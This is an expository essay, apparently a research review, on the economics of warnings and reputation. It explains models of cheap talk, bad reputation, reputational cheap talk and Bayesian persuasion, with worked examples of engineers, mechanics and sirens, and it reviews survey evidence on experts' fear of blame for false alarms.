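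In this version, an unbiased engineer may raise an alarm that she knows to be false. A biased engineer who plans to exploit the council's trust later may avoid false alarms early on, so that the council mistakes her for an engineer who always tells the truth. The unbiased engineer can then distinguish herself by raising a false alarm. Chen and Ishida prove that this can't happen with only two rounds, because an unbiased engineer and an always truthful one behave identically in the last round, so neither reputation is worth more than the other. The false alarm can even benefit the council if learning the engineer's type early is valuable enough.

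A council would have to be remarkably sophisticated to trust an engineer more because of a proven false alarm. The receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment were easily deceived, so this possibility seems more useful as a caution against reading too much into outspokenness than as a prediction about real warners.

Doubts about skill can matter more in practice. In *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017), a client is unsure both whether an expert is biased and whether her information is any good. The expert earns a fixed fee and wants the client to hire her again. If the client keeps only experts whose advice proves correct, each expert's best chance of keeping her job is to report what she sees, even if she is biased. A strong concern for reputation can then lead experts to report truthfully, whereas in Morris's game it prevents them from doing so.

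If biased and unbiased experts all tell the truth, the client learns how skilled they are but not which ones are biased. When biased experts sometimes lie, they make more mistakes, so a client who dismisses experts for being wrong dismisses more of the biased ones. Pavesi and Scotti find that such lying can leave the client better off overall if most experts are skilled and later decisions matter more than current ones.

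Morris's problem can also arise in their model. Suppose a patient always leaves a doctor who recommends an operation that the doctor would profit from, whether or not the advice was right. An unbiased doctor will then never recommend it, even to patients who need it. When doctors care strongly about their reputations, this can happen, or they can all tell the truth, depending on whether patients penalize mistakes or the recommendation itself. By the same logic, an audience that wants honest warnings should judge warners on their records, including misses, and not penalize them merely for raising an alarm.

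### Verifiable warnings and advance commitment

*Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) shows that an adviser may withhold even hard evidence. An engineer with a photograph of a crack may keep it to herself, although the council wouldn't need to trust her to believe it. In the model, the adviser can hide evidence but can't invent it, and may not have found any. The audience therefore can't tell an adviser who found nothing from one who is hiding something.

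What matters is who is more likely to find the evidence. Suppose 80% of engineers are unbiased. If there is a crack, an unbiased engineer finds it 10% of the time, while a biased one, who looks harder because she wants the work, finds it 30% of the time. If all of them showed what they found, the council's confidence that an engineer with a photograph was unbiased would fall to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 57%.

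The photograph proves that the crack exists, but it also makes people wonder why she was looking for it. In one of Orzach's examples, advisers who care enough about their reputations all hide such evidence, even though biased advisers, unbiased advisers and the audience would all prefer the audience to act on it. But if unbiased advisers are more likely than biased ones to find the evidence, hiding it looks suspicious, and advisers who care enough about their reputations all disclose everything.

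Orzach's remedy is for advisers to commit to full disclosure before they know what they will find. An engineer could promise to publish the results of every inspection, good or bad. The council can then assume that anyone who refuses is biased. An engineer can no longer protect her reputation by hiding a bad result. If biased and unbiased engineers both care enough about their reputations, both will promise full disclosure and the council will learn everything they find.

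Researchers already do something similar when they register a plan that says which results they will report. About a third of economists who run randomized trials submit such plans, according to a review that Orzach cites. He acknowledges that researchers can rarely commit to a plan on their own, so a journal or sponsor with access to the data may have to enforce it. For the dam, the river authority could hold the inspection records and publish them on a fixed date. The council should insist on seeing all the records, because a biased engineer who cares little about her reputation could otherwise use the arrangement to commit to a slanted selection.

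## How an audience can stop listening for good

In Morris's game, the council hears from its engineer again in the second round, even if the first badly damaged her reputation. Many audiences can instead drop an adviser, and then they learn nothing more about her. Ely and Välimäki (2003) found in *Bad Reputation* that when an expert's customers can leave, her wish to look honest can destroy the whole value of her advice, both to her and to them.

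The expert in the model is a car mechanic who meets a new customer each period. The customer's car needs a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants the right repair as much as the customer does, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers know which repairs she has made, but not whether the cars needed them.

In terms of warnings, replacing the engine is like issuing a costly alarm, and doing a tune-up is like giving reassurance. An unneeded replacement is a false alarm, and a tune-up for a car that needed a new engine is a miss. Customers who stay away are like an audience that has stopped listening.

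### Eight honest alarms

Suppose a right repair is worth 1 to the customer, a wrong one costs 2, and staying away is worth nothing. A bad mechanic still makes the right repair half the time, by luck. If the mechanic is bad with probability *µ*, and a good one always tells the truth, hiring her is worth on average

(1 − *µ*) + *µ*(½ × 1 − ½ × 2) = 1 − 1.5*µ*.

Customers therefore leave once *µ* is above two-thirds. A bad mechanic always recommends an engine and a good one does so half the time, so each engine doubles the odds that she is bad. From an initial suspicion of 1%, an unbroken run of engines has this effect:

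| Engines in a row | Chance that the mechanic is bad | Value of hiring her next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 39% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 72% | −0.08 |

The mechanic loses her business once she replaces an eighth engine, even if all eight cars needed a new one. Later customers can't check whether those replacements were necessary, so correct alarms hurt her business as much as false ones would. The cry-wolf effect, by contrast, requires people to have seen that earlier alarms were false.

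A single tune-up recommendation at any point would have shown that she was good, since a bad mechanic never makes one. A good mechanic who told the truth would have only a 1 in 256 chance of recommending engine replacements for her first eight customers. The trouble comes from what she does to avoid such a record, though the risk itself seems small when the same record drives bad mechanics out of business.

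### How trust fails earlier and earlier

Suppose a good mechanic has recommended seven engines in a row, and the next car needs one too. If she recommends the engine, she gains 1 but never works again. If she recommends a tune-up, she loses 2, because she shares the customer's loss, but she proves that she isn't the bad type and can expect to gain 1 from every later customer. The wrong repair leaves her 3 worse off today, so it is worthwhile if she expects more than three further customers. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that, in general, her discount factor, the weight she puts on the next period relative to this one, must exceed (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*), where *u* is the gain from a right repair and *w* the loss from a wrong one, which gives 3/4 in this example.

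The eighth customer can work this out too. At this point, whatever the car needs, a good mechanic will recommend a tune-up and a bad one will recommend an engine. Either way the repair is right half the time and hiring her is worth −0.5, so the customer stays away however likely the mechanic is to be good.

Seven engines are therefore already enough to end her business. After six engines, a mechanic now faces the same temptation, and her next customer foresees it and stays away, so six are enough too. The same reasoning applies to each smaller number, back to the first customer, who stays away even though the mechanic is 99% likely to be good.

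The mechanic can't avoid this outcome by telling the truth only some of the time. Wolitzky proves this by contradiction, starting from the highest level of suspicion at which any customer would still hire her. Just below that level, replacing one more engine would end her career and a tune-up would save it, so a patient mechanic always chooses the tune-up. No customer would then hire her at that level, which contradicts the starting assumption.

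This version of the result assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, a good mechanic gets some work in some equilibria, but her average gain shrinks towards zero as she becomes more patient. Those equilibria are implausible because they require customers to turn away a mechanic they know to be good.

### A record that stops growing

Villagers who no longer run when the boy shouts can still see whether a wolf comes, and if one does, he regains some credibility. A mechanic without customers can't regain hers this way, because nobody sees what she would have recommended. After eight engines, the customers' suspicion stays at 72% forever, even if she is a good mechanic who was unlucky. Economists call such a state absorbing, which means that it can be entered but never left.

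If trust fails from the very first customer, suspicion of the mechanic stays at only 1% forever. Nobody has accused her of anything or has evidence against her. Customers stay away because they expect her to protect her reputation at their expense, and without customers she can't show that she wouldn't.

Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, examines customers who see only the most recent periods, including those in which nobody hired the mechanic. If this memory is long, the collapse still happens, because of what Sperisen calls an echo. A customer who sees that all recent customers stayed away infers that someone earlier had a reason to, and stays away too. Later customers see only that nobody hired the mechanic, and do the same. With the numbers used here, Sperisen's theorem guarantees the collapse for a patient enough mechanic if customers can see at least 120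 periods back.

If customers see seven or fewer past periods, there is an equilibrium in which the mechanic always tells the truth and everyone hires her, because even seven engine replacements leave the suspicion that she is bad at 56%. The record is then useless, since it never persuades anyone to avoid a bad mechanic. Sperisen's two theorems don't settle what happens when customers see between eight and 119 periods.

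Sperisen also models word of mouth, which works better. Customers hear about the previous period with some probability λ, the one before with probability λ², and so on. If each customer's experience reaches no more than about 0.5 later customers on average, a good mechanic tells the truth, because no single recommendation affects enough of her future business to be worth falsifying. Some customers still hear enough to avoid a bad mechanic. Incomplete information about the past can therefore serve an audience better than a full record, at least when a full record would scare honest experts into misbehaving.

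### When reputation does this kind of damage

Reputation improves behavior in most economic models of it. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) worked out which features of the mechanic's situation reverse this. The audience must be free not to take part, and if it doesn't, it must not see what the expert would have done. Every action that makes taking part worthwhile must also risk looking like the work of a bad type. The honest mechanic meets this condition because she can't be useful without sometimes recommending a new engine. Finally, she must have another action that makes her look better but serves the customer worse, such as the unneeded tune-up.

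This can also happen when no one is giving advice. Ely and colleagues describe a teacher whose students decide whether to enroll by looking at the course's past evaluations. Good teaching earns a good evaluation 90% of the time, while doctoring the forms earns one every time. After a run of bad luck, the teacher is tempted to doctor the forms. A teacher who plans to do so has no reason to teach well, and students don't enroll because they foresee this.

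The suspected bias can also be in the opposite direction, as in Morris's game. Ely and colleagues give the example of an honest stockbroker who predicts bad times so that clients won't mistake her for one who always says times are good. If a persuasive case for bad times takes more work to make when times are good, she is less tempted to mislead them and the result no longer holds. The result may still hold if an honest report takes more work than a misleading one.

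Leaving must also be the worst thing the audience can do to the expert. In one of their examples, the audience sometimes discovers a false reassurance and punishes the expert more severely than it could by leaving. Fear of that punishment keeps her honest. Legal liability for false reassurance could have the same effect, but it would also give advisers a reason to warn too much.

### What keeps an audience listening

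A good mechanic in this model is honest only as long as honesty serves her and her customers over her whole career. Some mechanics may instead be committed to honesty, and would recommend the eighth engine even if it hurt their business. With the payoffs used here, if customers think the chance that a mechanic is this type is above one-third, they will hire her even if they expect the worst of all the others. A good mechanic without this commitment can then remove suspicion by recommending a tune-up early on, and if she is patient, she does almost as well as if nobody had suspected her.

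When committed and bad types are both rare, the committed ones must outnumber the bad ones many times over to keep the audience from leaving, and the necessary ratio grows without limit as both become rarer. An audience that is 99% sure its adviser means well may still leave if it thinks almost no adviser would put the truth before her career. Sperisen cites a Gallup poll from December 2013 in which 69% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of doctors as high or very high, compared with 29% for car mechanics and 20% for lawyers. These ratings suggest that some professions start much further from losing their audience than others, although they don't measure how many doctors would sacrifice their practice for a correct diagnosis.

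Ely and colleagues prove that public evidence about whether each new engine was needed is certain to solve the problem only if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose a good mechanic's diagnosis is right 95% of the time and everyone learns whether the car worked afterwards. A new engine that fixes the car raises the odds that she is bad by only 5%, while one that doesn't fix it multiplies them by 20. If customers initially see a 1% chance that she is bad, two failed engines end her business, and so do about a hundred successful ones in a row. There is still a point at which recommending one more engine would drive customers away, so the argument about the last recommendation can still start there.

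However, the theorem guarantees a collapse only if the mechanic is patient enough, and the patience required grows without limit as the evidence improves. The model gives no firm reason to expect a collapse for someone with an ordinary career and a record that others can mostly check.

An expert can also pay people to listen. In another variation, the mechanic can give the customer money along with the repair. If the gift is worth more than 0.5, customers come even if they expect a thoughtless repair, and a good mechanic can use the gift to show that she isn't the bad type. A smaller gift changes nothing. The larger gift works partly because the bad mechanic in the model never gives money away. In practice, a dishonest mechanic might do so if the income from replacing engines covered the gift.

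Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the loss when customers, as well as the mechanic, have long-run objectives. A customer who visits only once won't accept a bad repair just so later customers can learn from it, but one who expects to return might. Even if a good mechanic always began with a tune-up, whatever the car needed, the customer would lose an average of 0.5 on the first visit and learn the mechanic's type. If there is a 99% chance that the mechanic is good, a single later visit would more than make up for that loss.

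Long relationships don't always solve the problem. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell model an expert who wants the client to keep trying her for as long as possible, whether or not she has anything to offer, and find that the pressure to look useful can again be far too strong.

### Audiences that cannot leave

Public warnings usually lack the feature that makes the mechanic's loss permanent, because people can observe the warnings and their outcomes whether or not they act on them. People who have stopped taking shelter when a tornado siren sounds still can't easily avoid hearing it, and they will probably find out whether there was a tornado, so they can still learn that a later warning was correct.

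A mixed audience can protect a warner in the same way. Suppose some of the mechanic's customers are captive and must hire her whatever her record. After eight engines the others leave, but the first captive customer who needs a tune-up restores her good name. If *k* is the share of captive customers, a truthful mechanic will lose on average 2(1 − *k*)/*k* of the others before that happens. At *k* = 40% that is three customers, exactly the same loss she would take from the dishonest tune-up. With a larger captive share, even the most patient mechanic does better by telling the truth, and trust doesn't collapse.

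The model fits private advice much better, especially where acting on an alarm hides whether it was needed. An inspector who works for many dam owners is in almost the same position as the mechanic. As with the Y2K repairs, an owner who raises the dam will never know whether the old one would have held. Other owners may hear only that this inspector always demands expensive work. They can hire someone else, so the inspector may pass a doubtful dam to show that she is reasonable.

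It is uncertain whether people would go that far. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) ran a laboratory experiment that varied whether new partners could see a player's past choices. Reputation seldom did harm. When players' concern for their reputation conflicted with their concern for the other person, concern for the other person was much stronger, so they were less willing than Ely and Välimäki's mechanic to hurt someone to look honest. Reputation also did less good than theory predicts.

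Real audiences also come back, but slowly. Fujiwara-Greve, Greve and Jonsson (2016), in *Asymmetry of Customer Loss and Recovery Under Endogenous Partnerships*, start from the observation that firms lose customers quickly on imprecise information and regain them slowly. Their evidence concerns firms, and a warner's audience may behave differently. But a slow recovery can do as much harm as no recovery if the dam fails before the owners start listening again.

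## Warners who want to look accurate

The engineer and the mechanic held back because they feared people would think they wanted the work. An engineer whose motives nobody doubts may still hold back, because a false alarm could make her look bad at her job. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert in this position. She sees a private signal, such as a high reading on a gauge, and sends the council a message about it. The council later learns what happened, compares this with her message and revises its opinion of her ability. In the basic model, she doesn't know her own ability and cares only about the council's opinion of it.

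### Why a rare danger goes unreported

Suppose a council's dam has a 5% chance of overflowing this year. A good engineer's signal is right 90% of the time and a poor one's 50%. The council thinks its engineer is equally likely to be good or poor, so on average her signal is right 70% of the time. Her signal now indicates danger, which raises the chance of an overflow to 11%. If an overflow would cost the council ten times as much as protection, it should act on any chance above 10%, so it needs to hear about her signal.

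If the council expects her to report whatever she sees, a report that proves right raises the probability that she is good from 50% to 64%. One that proves wrong lowers it to 17%. Her prospects are then:

| Her report | Reputation if the dam overflows (11% likely) | Reputation if it doesn't (89% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 64% | 17% | 22% |
| "Safe" | 17% | 64% | 59% |

She does much better by saying that the dam is safe. But the council can work out that she would say this whatever she saw, so it learns nothing from her, and only a babbling equilibrium is left.

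In this two-signal version, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest reporting can be an equilibrium only if the base rate lies between 1 − γ and γ, where γ is the expert's average accuracy. Here the range is 30% to 70%. For a disaster with a base rate of 1%, she would have to be right at least 99% of the time. That is, her alarm must be more likely true than false. The council wants to hear of any danger whose probability is above its cost-loss ratio, here 10%, but she won't report one below 50%, and many worthwhile warnings of rare disasters fall between the two.

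The engineer slants her reports toward what people already expect, so in a year when everyone expects a flood she would suppress evidence that the dam is safe. In Morris's game, the direction of the slant depends on which bias the council suspects. Missing a danger also improves her reputation in that game, but in this model it hurts her reputation as much as a false alarm does.

The result depends heavily on the kind of mistakes poor engineers make. In the example, poor engineers see danger half the time and good ones only 14% of the time, so an alarm is already a sign of a poor engineer. Suppose instead that poor engineers see danger 10% of the time regardless of the truth, while good ones see it in 90% of dangerous years and 5% of safe ones. Signs of danger now imply a 26% chance of an overflow. An engineer who sees them will have an average reputation of 48% if she reports them and 41%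 if she says "safe", so she raises the alarm, although it will be false about three times in four. An audience that suspects its experts of missing dangers can therefore expect more honest warnings than one that suspects them of seeing danger everywhere.

### Why the strength of the evidence gets lost

Real evidence comes in degrees, which makes full honesty harder. With two signals, the engineer must either tell the truth or say the opposite, and telling the truth can be clearly better for her reputation. With a continuous scale, she can adjust her report slightly. If the council took every report at face value, the report that maximized her expected reputation would rarely match her evidence exactly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full truth-telling is therefore impossible except in special cases, such as when nobody has any prior expectation about the question or when the evidence is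 either perfect or worthless.

Suppose everyone expects the river to crest at four meters, but the engineer's instruments indicate eight. If the shared expectation and the reading deserve equal weight, her best estimate is six. The council thinks she is reporting her raw reading and will judge her skill by how close it is to the eventual crest, so she claims a reading of six. The council averages this with its own expectation of four and prepares for five.

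A council that understands the forecaster's incentives will stop taking her figures at face value, but it can't recover her original reading. Ottaviani and Sørensen found in *Professional Advice* (2002) that, under fairly natural assumptions, an expert can credibly convey at most the direction of her evidence. The forecaster can credibly say that the river will be higher than usual, but not whether the flooding will be minor or catastrophic. On average she gains nothing from distorting her figures, because a rational council discounts what she says.

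Experts who know their own ability behave somewhat differently. They may exaggerate to look able, because able experts hold stronger beliefs. In the most informative equilibrium of the two-signal model, when one outcome is strongly expected, an able expert with contrary evidence always reports it, while a weak one does so only sometimes. An able engineer might then warn of an overflow that she thinks is unlikely. Competition between experts makes no difference if their errors are independent and they speak at the same time, even if they care about their relative standing.

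### Safety in company

Experts who speak in turn can hear each other, which gives them another reason to stay quiet. Scharfstein and Stein modeled this in 1990 with two experts, assuming that good experts tend to see the same evidence. If both are wrong, they may have been misled by evidence that would have fooled any good expert, an excuse that isn't available to an expert who is wrong alone.

To see how much this can matter, suppose danger and safety are equally likely and each of two engineers is equally likely to be good or poor. Good engineers all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and poor ones toss separate coins. If both report honestly, the second engineer's reputation becomes:

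| | Same report as the first engineer | Different report |
|---|---|---|
| **She is right** | 65% | 53% |
| **She is wrong** | 46% | 13% |

If the first engineer says "safe" and the second sees danger, their signals cancel out and the second thinks danger is 50% likely. Her average reputation will be 56% if she agrees and 33% if she dissents, so she also says "safe".

Scharfstein and Stein attributed this mainly to the shared evidence, but Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts can fail to report honestly even when their errors are independent. With the same average accuracy of 65%, two honest reports of safety reduce the chance of danger from 50% to 22%. A third engineer who sees danger is then in the same position as one who sees weak evidence of a rare disaster, and she keeps her evidence to herself. Ten engineers who say in turn that a dam is safe may therefore provide little more evidence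 than the first two. A council would learn more by collecting their opinions before they hear one another.

### What people say they would do

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, tested for this kind of reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 people. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a very dangerous new virus within three years. The virus would kill millions, but they could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. By the cost-loss rule, the vaccine is worth buying if the virus would do more than $200 billion of damage.

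Half the participants would have to warn publicly and half could do so anonymously. The researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likelihood of warning was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame made people less willing to warn, but even the public group leaned toward warning.

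In a second study, researchers tested whether fear of blame is greater when the danger is unlikely. They told 539 Americans to imagine a deadly storm. Some were told it was 1% likely but would kill 100 million people, and others that it was 99% likely and would kill one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. Participants could warn people publicly or give up a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously. Those given the unlikely storm were more willing to pay (3.67 versus 3.24 on average) and more afraid of blame (4.39 versus 3.65). In a Chinese version with 381 people, participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

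Professionals gave similar answers. Among 498 elected local officials in the United States, those who imagined a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue were more eager to warn anonymously than those who imagined a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The study also asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning about AI risks over the next five years. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for an unlikely but severe risk and 2.96 for a likely but moderate one, although they were told that both were equally important to prepare for.

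People were also much more willing to warn if others had already done so, as we would expect if warning alongside others reduces the blame. Caviola and colleagues use a simulation to show how this can start a cascade. The people who think the danger is most likely, or who mind blame least, warn first and make it easier for the next person to do so.

Because the researchers varied the scenarios, these studies are good evidence that anonymity and probability affect what people say they would do. They are much weaker evidence about how often real experts suppress a warning. No participant's career was at stake, and nobody actually paid the quarter of a month's income. The scenarios also supplied the probability, whereas a real expert would have to defend their own estimate. The storm study changed the death toll along with the probability, so either could have influenced the answers. The machine-learning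 researchers reported how much they would worry about criticism, but that worry might not stop them from speaking. They may also have expected critics to call the severe risk far-fetched before anyone could see whether it came true.

Real behavior suggests that fear of blame is one obstacle among several. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (2026) covers 232 nurses who had failed to report such incidents. About 45% gave fear of blame or of seeming careless as a strong reason. As their single most important reason, 29 chose fear of blame and 32 chose a reporting process that was too long or complicated. The incidents had already happened, so a nurse who reported one would have run less risk of being wrong than someone who predicts a disaster.

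### Outcome bias

Warners have some reason to expect unfair blame because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. For example, a bet that pays $10 if a die lands on four and costs $1 otherwise is worth about 83 cents on average, so taking it is a good decision even if you lose. Caviola and colleagues found that judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to assess other people's decisions fairly, thought a warning less justified when the danger did not occur.

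Some adjustment is reasonable, since the outcome is evidence about how good the warner's estimate was. But for a 5% warning that evidence is very weak, as the Bayesian arithmetic showed. It is also better evidence of the warner's skill than of whether her information justified the warning.

People may also change their estimate of the probability once they know the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants, in which people thought harm had been more probable if they knew that it had occurred. An audience that does this will remember a 5% danger that didn't happen as smaller than 5%, and the person who warned of it as more alarmist than she was.

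Outcome bias should also hurt experts who stay silent before a disaster, but only if someone knows they had an opinion. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the council always asks the engineer, so her silence counts as a forecast of safety. If nobody asks an expert, her silence leaves no record of a forecast, so she can be blamed for a false alarm but not for a miss.

### Making it safer to warn

Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously through channels that publish each warning with its evidence and a description of the expert's qualifications. This would remove the fear of personal blame. But their virus study simply told participants that decision-makers would listen, and anonymity makes it harder to get decision-makers to listen. In the engineer example, an honest alarm raises the council's estimate of the chance of an overflow from 5% to 11%. If half the people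 using the channel would send an alarm whatever they saw, the same alarm raises the estimate only to 6.4%, and the council should no longer act. Lasting pseudonyms would let the audience track each warner's record, though warners would then start protecting their pseudonyms' reputations.

People don't always use the reporting channels they have. The hospital staff interviewed for *Making soft intelligence hard* had many ways to report concerns but still left some unspoken, especially suspicions about colleagues. They were more comfortable reporting faulty equipment. One person worried about what would happen if the suspicion proved wrong. Legal protection can stop an employer from firing a warner, but her colleagues may still think she is foolish. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, includes protections for AI whistleblowers, according to AIWI, an organization that helps people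 in the industry raise concerns.

Joint letters spread the blame among the signatories and spare anyone from having to go first. This also means that some people may sign only because others have, as the second expert in Scharfstein and Stein's model repeats the first one's report. A letter with 100 signatures therefore isn't 100 independent warnings.

Caviola and colleagues also propose that institutions regularly ask experts for all the dangers they see, including unlikely ones, with an estimate for each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts. An expert who answers a routine question doesn't have to volunteer a warning and risk looking alarmist, and her answers in quiet years go on record too. This seems the most promising of the proposals, but asking alone would not be enough. Ottaviani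 and Sørensen's engineer shades her answer even though the council asks for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that explicit payments could restore honesty, which proper scoring rules are designed to do.

What happens to the expert after a false alarm also matters. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) models experts who choose between safe and risky projects, which is a different problem from choosing what to say. If the safe choice reveals nothing about their skill, and failures are as likely as successes to count toward their record, concern for reputation need not make them cautious, because a risky project leaves their expected reputation unchanged. They become cautious if a loss of reputation hurts them more than an equal gain helps, or if a failure is more likely than a success to end the working relationship. By analogy, an institution that asks for warnings of unlikely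 events should keep consulting the people who give them, even though most of those events will not happen.

Stating the probability is the easiest remedy, since a warner can do it without anyone's permission. Caviola and colleagues found that people blamed a warner less for a false alarm, and trusted her more, if she had said how likely she thought the danger was. Research on winter weather warnings, reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), also found more trust and compliance when the warning gave a probability. These results are more encouraging than Woods's parable, in which the villagers heard "5%" and still felt deceived. The engineer should therefore tell the council "11%" and explain why that is enough to act on. If she can answer only "danger" or "safe", she must either raise an alarm that will probably be false or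 give a reassurance she doesn't believe.

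## Choosing the threshold for an alarm

An engineer who can say only "danger" or "safe" has to choose a threshold, the lowest chance of danger at which she will say "danger". If she wants what the council wants, the cost-loss rule gives the threshold. If she wants more protection than the council does, she will prefer a lower threshold, and a council that knows this may ignore her. How low she can set the threshold without being ignored depends on whether she can commit to a rule in advance and on how the audience reacts to false alarms.

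### The most alarms a rational audience will obey

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the most a sender can achieve by committing in advance to a rule for what it will say in each case. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then does what is best for her.

Suppose each storm has a 5% chance of endangering the dam, and the engineer can tell for certain from her instruments whether it has. The council protects the town only if it thinks danger is at least 20% likely. The engineer is biased, as in Morris's game, and wants the town protected whether or not there is danger. Before the first storm, she programs a siren and publishes the program.

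If the siren sounds only when the dam is in danger, the council acts in 5% of storms. She can get five times as much protection by having it sound in every dangerous storm and also in a share *x* of the safe ones. The chance of danger after an alarm is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*x*),

which equals 20% when *x* is 4/19, or about 21%. In 100 storms the siren will sound 25 times on average, for 5 dangerous storms and 20 safe ones. Four-fifths of the alarms are false and the council knows it, but it obeys every one because a 20% chance of danger is just enough to justify protection.

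In general, if the base rate is *b* and the audience acts when the probability is at least *t*, the sender can raise the alarm on a share *b*/*t* of occasions, and a share 1 − *t* of the alarms will be false. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation gets 60% of defendants convicted.

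The council gains nothing from this siren. If protection costs 1 unit and an unprotected disaster costs 5, then over 100 storms the council loses 25 units to five disasters if it ignores the siren, and spends 25 units on 25 alarms if it obeys. Obeying a siren that sounded only for real danger would cost 5 units. An audience can therefore be right to obey every alarm from a source and still be no better off than it would be without that source.

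The engineer also has no margin for error. If the siren sounds in 26 of 100 storms instead of 25, the chance of danger after an alarm drops to 19.2%, and the council ignores all 26 alarms, including the five real ones. If she thinks the council's threshold is equally likely to be 20% or 25%, she should program only 20 alarms per 100 storms, because the council will obey them at either threshold. With 25 alarms, there is only a 50% chance that the council will obey them.

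A warner who is never certain can use the same method by giving the same alarm for weak and strong evidence. The shepherd wants help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, while the neighbors want to come only when it is above 10%. Suppose he thinks the chance is 5% on 80 evenings and 40% on another 20. If he tells them the probability each time, they come only on the 20 evenings. If he shouts "wolf" on all 100, the average chance is 12%, which is above their threshold, so they come every time. If an evening's effort counts as a loss of 1 and a wolf that comes when they stay home as a loss of 10, their expected loss from answering every shout is 100, compared with 60 if he gave probabilities and 120 if they never came. A warner who wants more protection than the audience does therefore has a reason to prefer a plain alarm to a stated probability.

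### Why she has to commit

Suppose the engineer can decide whether to sound the siren after reading her instruments. Her rule is to stay silent four times in five when they show that the dam is safe, but if the council is going to obey the alarm, she would rather sound it every time. The council can work this out, so it treats an alarm as no evidence of danger. Because she can't commit to her rule, her alarms are cheap talk, and the share of storms in which the council acts falls from 25% to zero.

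Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is more common than it seems. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defendant, and leading medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered before enrolling patients. Schools commit to coarse grading policies. An automatic siren with a published trigger would also be a form of commitment if the engineer couldn't override it.

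The engineer's commitment also has to cover the tests she runs in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who announces one test publicly but can secretly run others and disclose only some of the results. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender would gain from picking among the results, no equilibrium gives the sender as much as full commitment would. In a cruder form of cheating, the engineer could discard a reassuring result and repeat the siren's test up to twice more. The siren would then sound in 51% of safe storms instead of 21%. The chance of danger given an alarm would be only 9%, and a council that suspected this would ignore the alarms.

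Repetition is a limited substitute for commitment, even though an engineer who cheats will accumulate too many false alarms. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, found that if each new audience sees the whole history of reports and outcomes, a sender can do as well as she would with commitment only if honest reporting is already her best rule. One false alarm doesn't show whether she followed her rule or broke it, so to stop her from breaking it, the audience has to punish her for every false alarm, including the ones the rule allows.

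Their later paper, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that a less detailed public record can avoid this loss. For example, the river authority could publish only how many alarms the siren gave over many storms and how many were real. The engineer could then give as many false alarms as her rule allows in total, but no more, without losing credibility after each one. This helps the engineer more than the council, which, as we saw, may gain nothing from her alarms.

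### An agency with a reputation to protect

*Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) studies a public agency whose audience, unlike the council in the siren example, doubts the accuracy of the agency's information. The paper's motivating example is the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts. Threats recur, and each time the agency privately receives early information and decides whether to warn a stakeholder, such as a member state, that can take precautions. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate that information is. A warning therefore affects both the stakeholder's response to the current threat and, once the outcome is known, its response to later ones.

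The agency's best policy depends on its reputation:

- If its reputation is low, it plays down some threats, and it does this more as its reputation improves.
- If its reputation is moderate, it discloses everything it knows.
- If its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates, and it does this more as its reputation gets worse.

Both distortions are therefore strongest when an agency's reputation is just outside the moderate range. For example, an agency with a good reputation exaggerates more than one with a nearly perfect reputation.

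A simplified case suggests why a respected agency might exaggerate. Suppose an accurate agency always knows whether danger is coming, while an inaccurate one sees signs of danger at random on 5% of occasions, which is also the base rate. If the agency reports honestly and its reputation is *r*, a warning implies a probability of danger of

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 5%.

If the agency's reputation is 90%, a warning implies a 90.5% chance of danger, well above the 20% the stakeholder needs to act. But a single false alarm would prove that the agency's information is poor, and its reputation would drop to zero. Now suppose the agency follows a known rule of also warning on 10% of the occasions that look safe to it. A warning then implies about a 32% chance of danger, so the stakeholder still acts. A false alarm now lowers the agency's reputation only from 90% to 86%, because it may have been one of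 the extra warnings the agency issued deliberately.

An agency with a reputation of 20% has little scope to issue extra alarms, because even its honest warnings imply only a 24% chance of danger, and extra alarms would soon push that below 20%. About three in four honest warnings will be false, and the first false one will end its influence. It may do better to preserve its reputation by not warning about some threats. As its reputation improves, it plays down more threats, presumably because it has more to lose.

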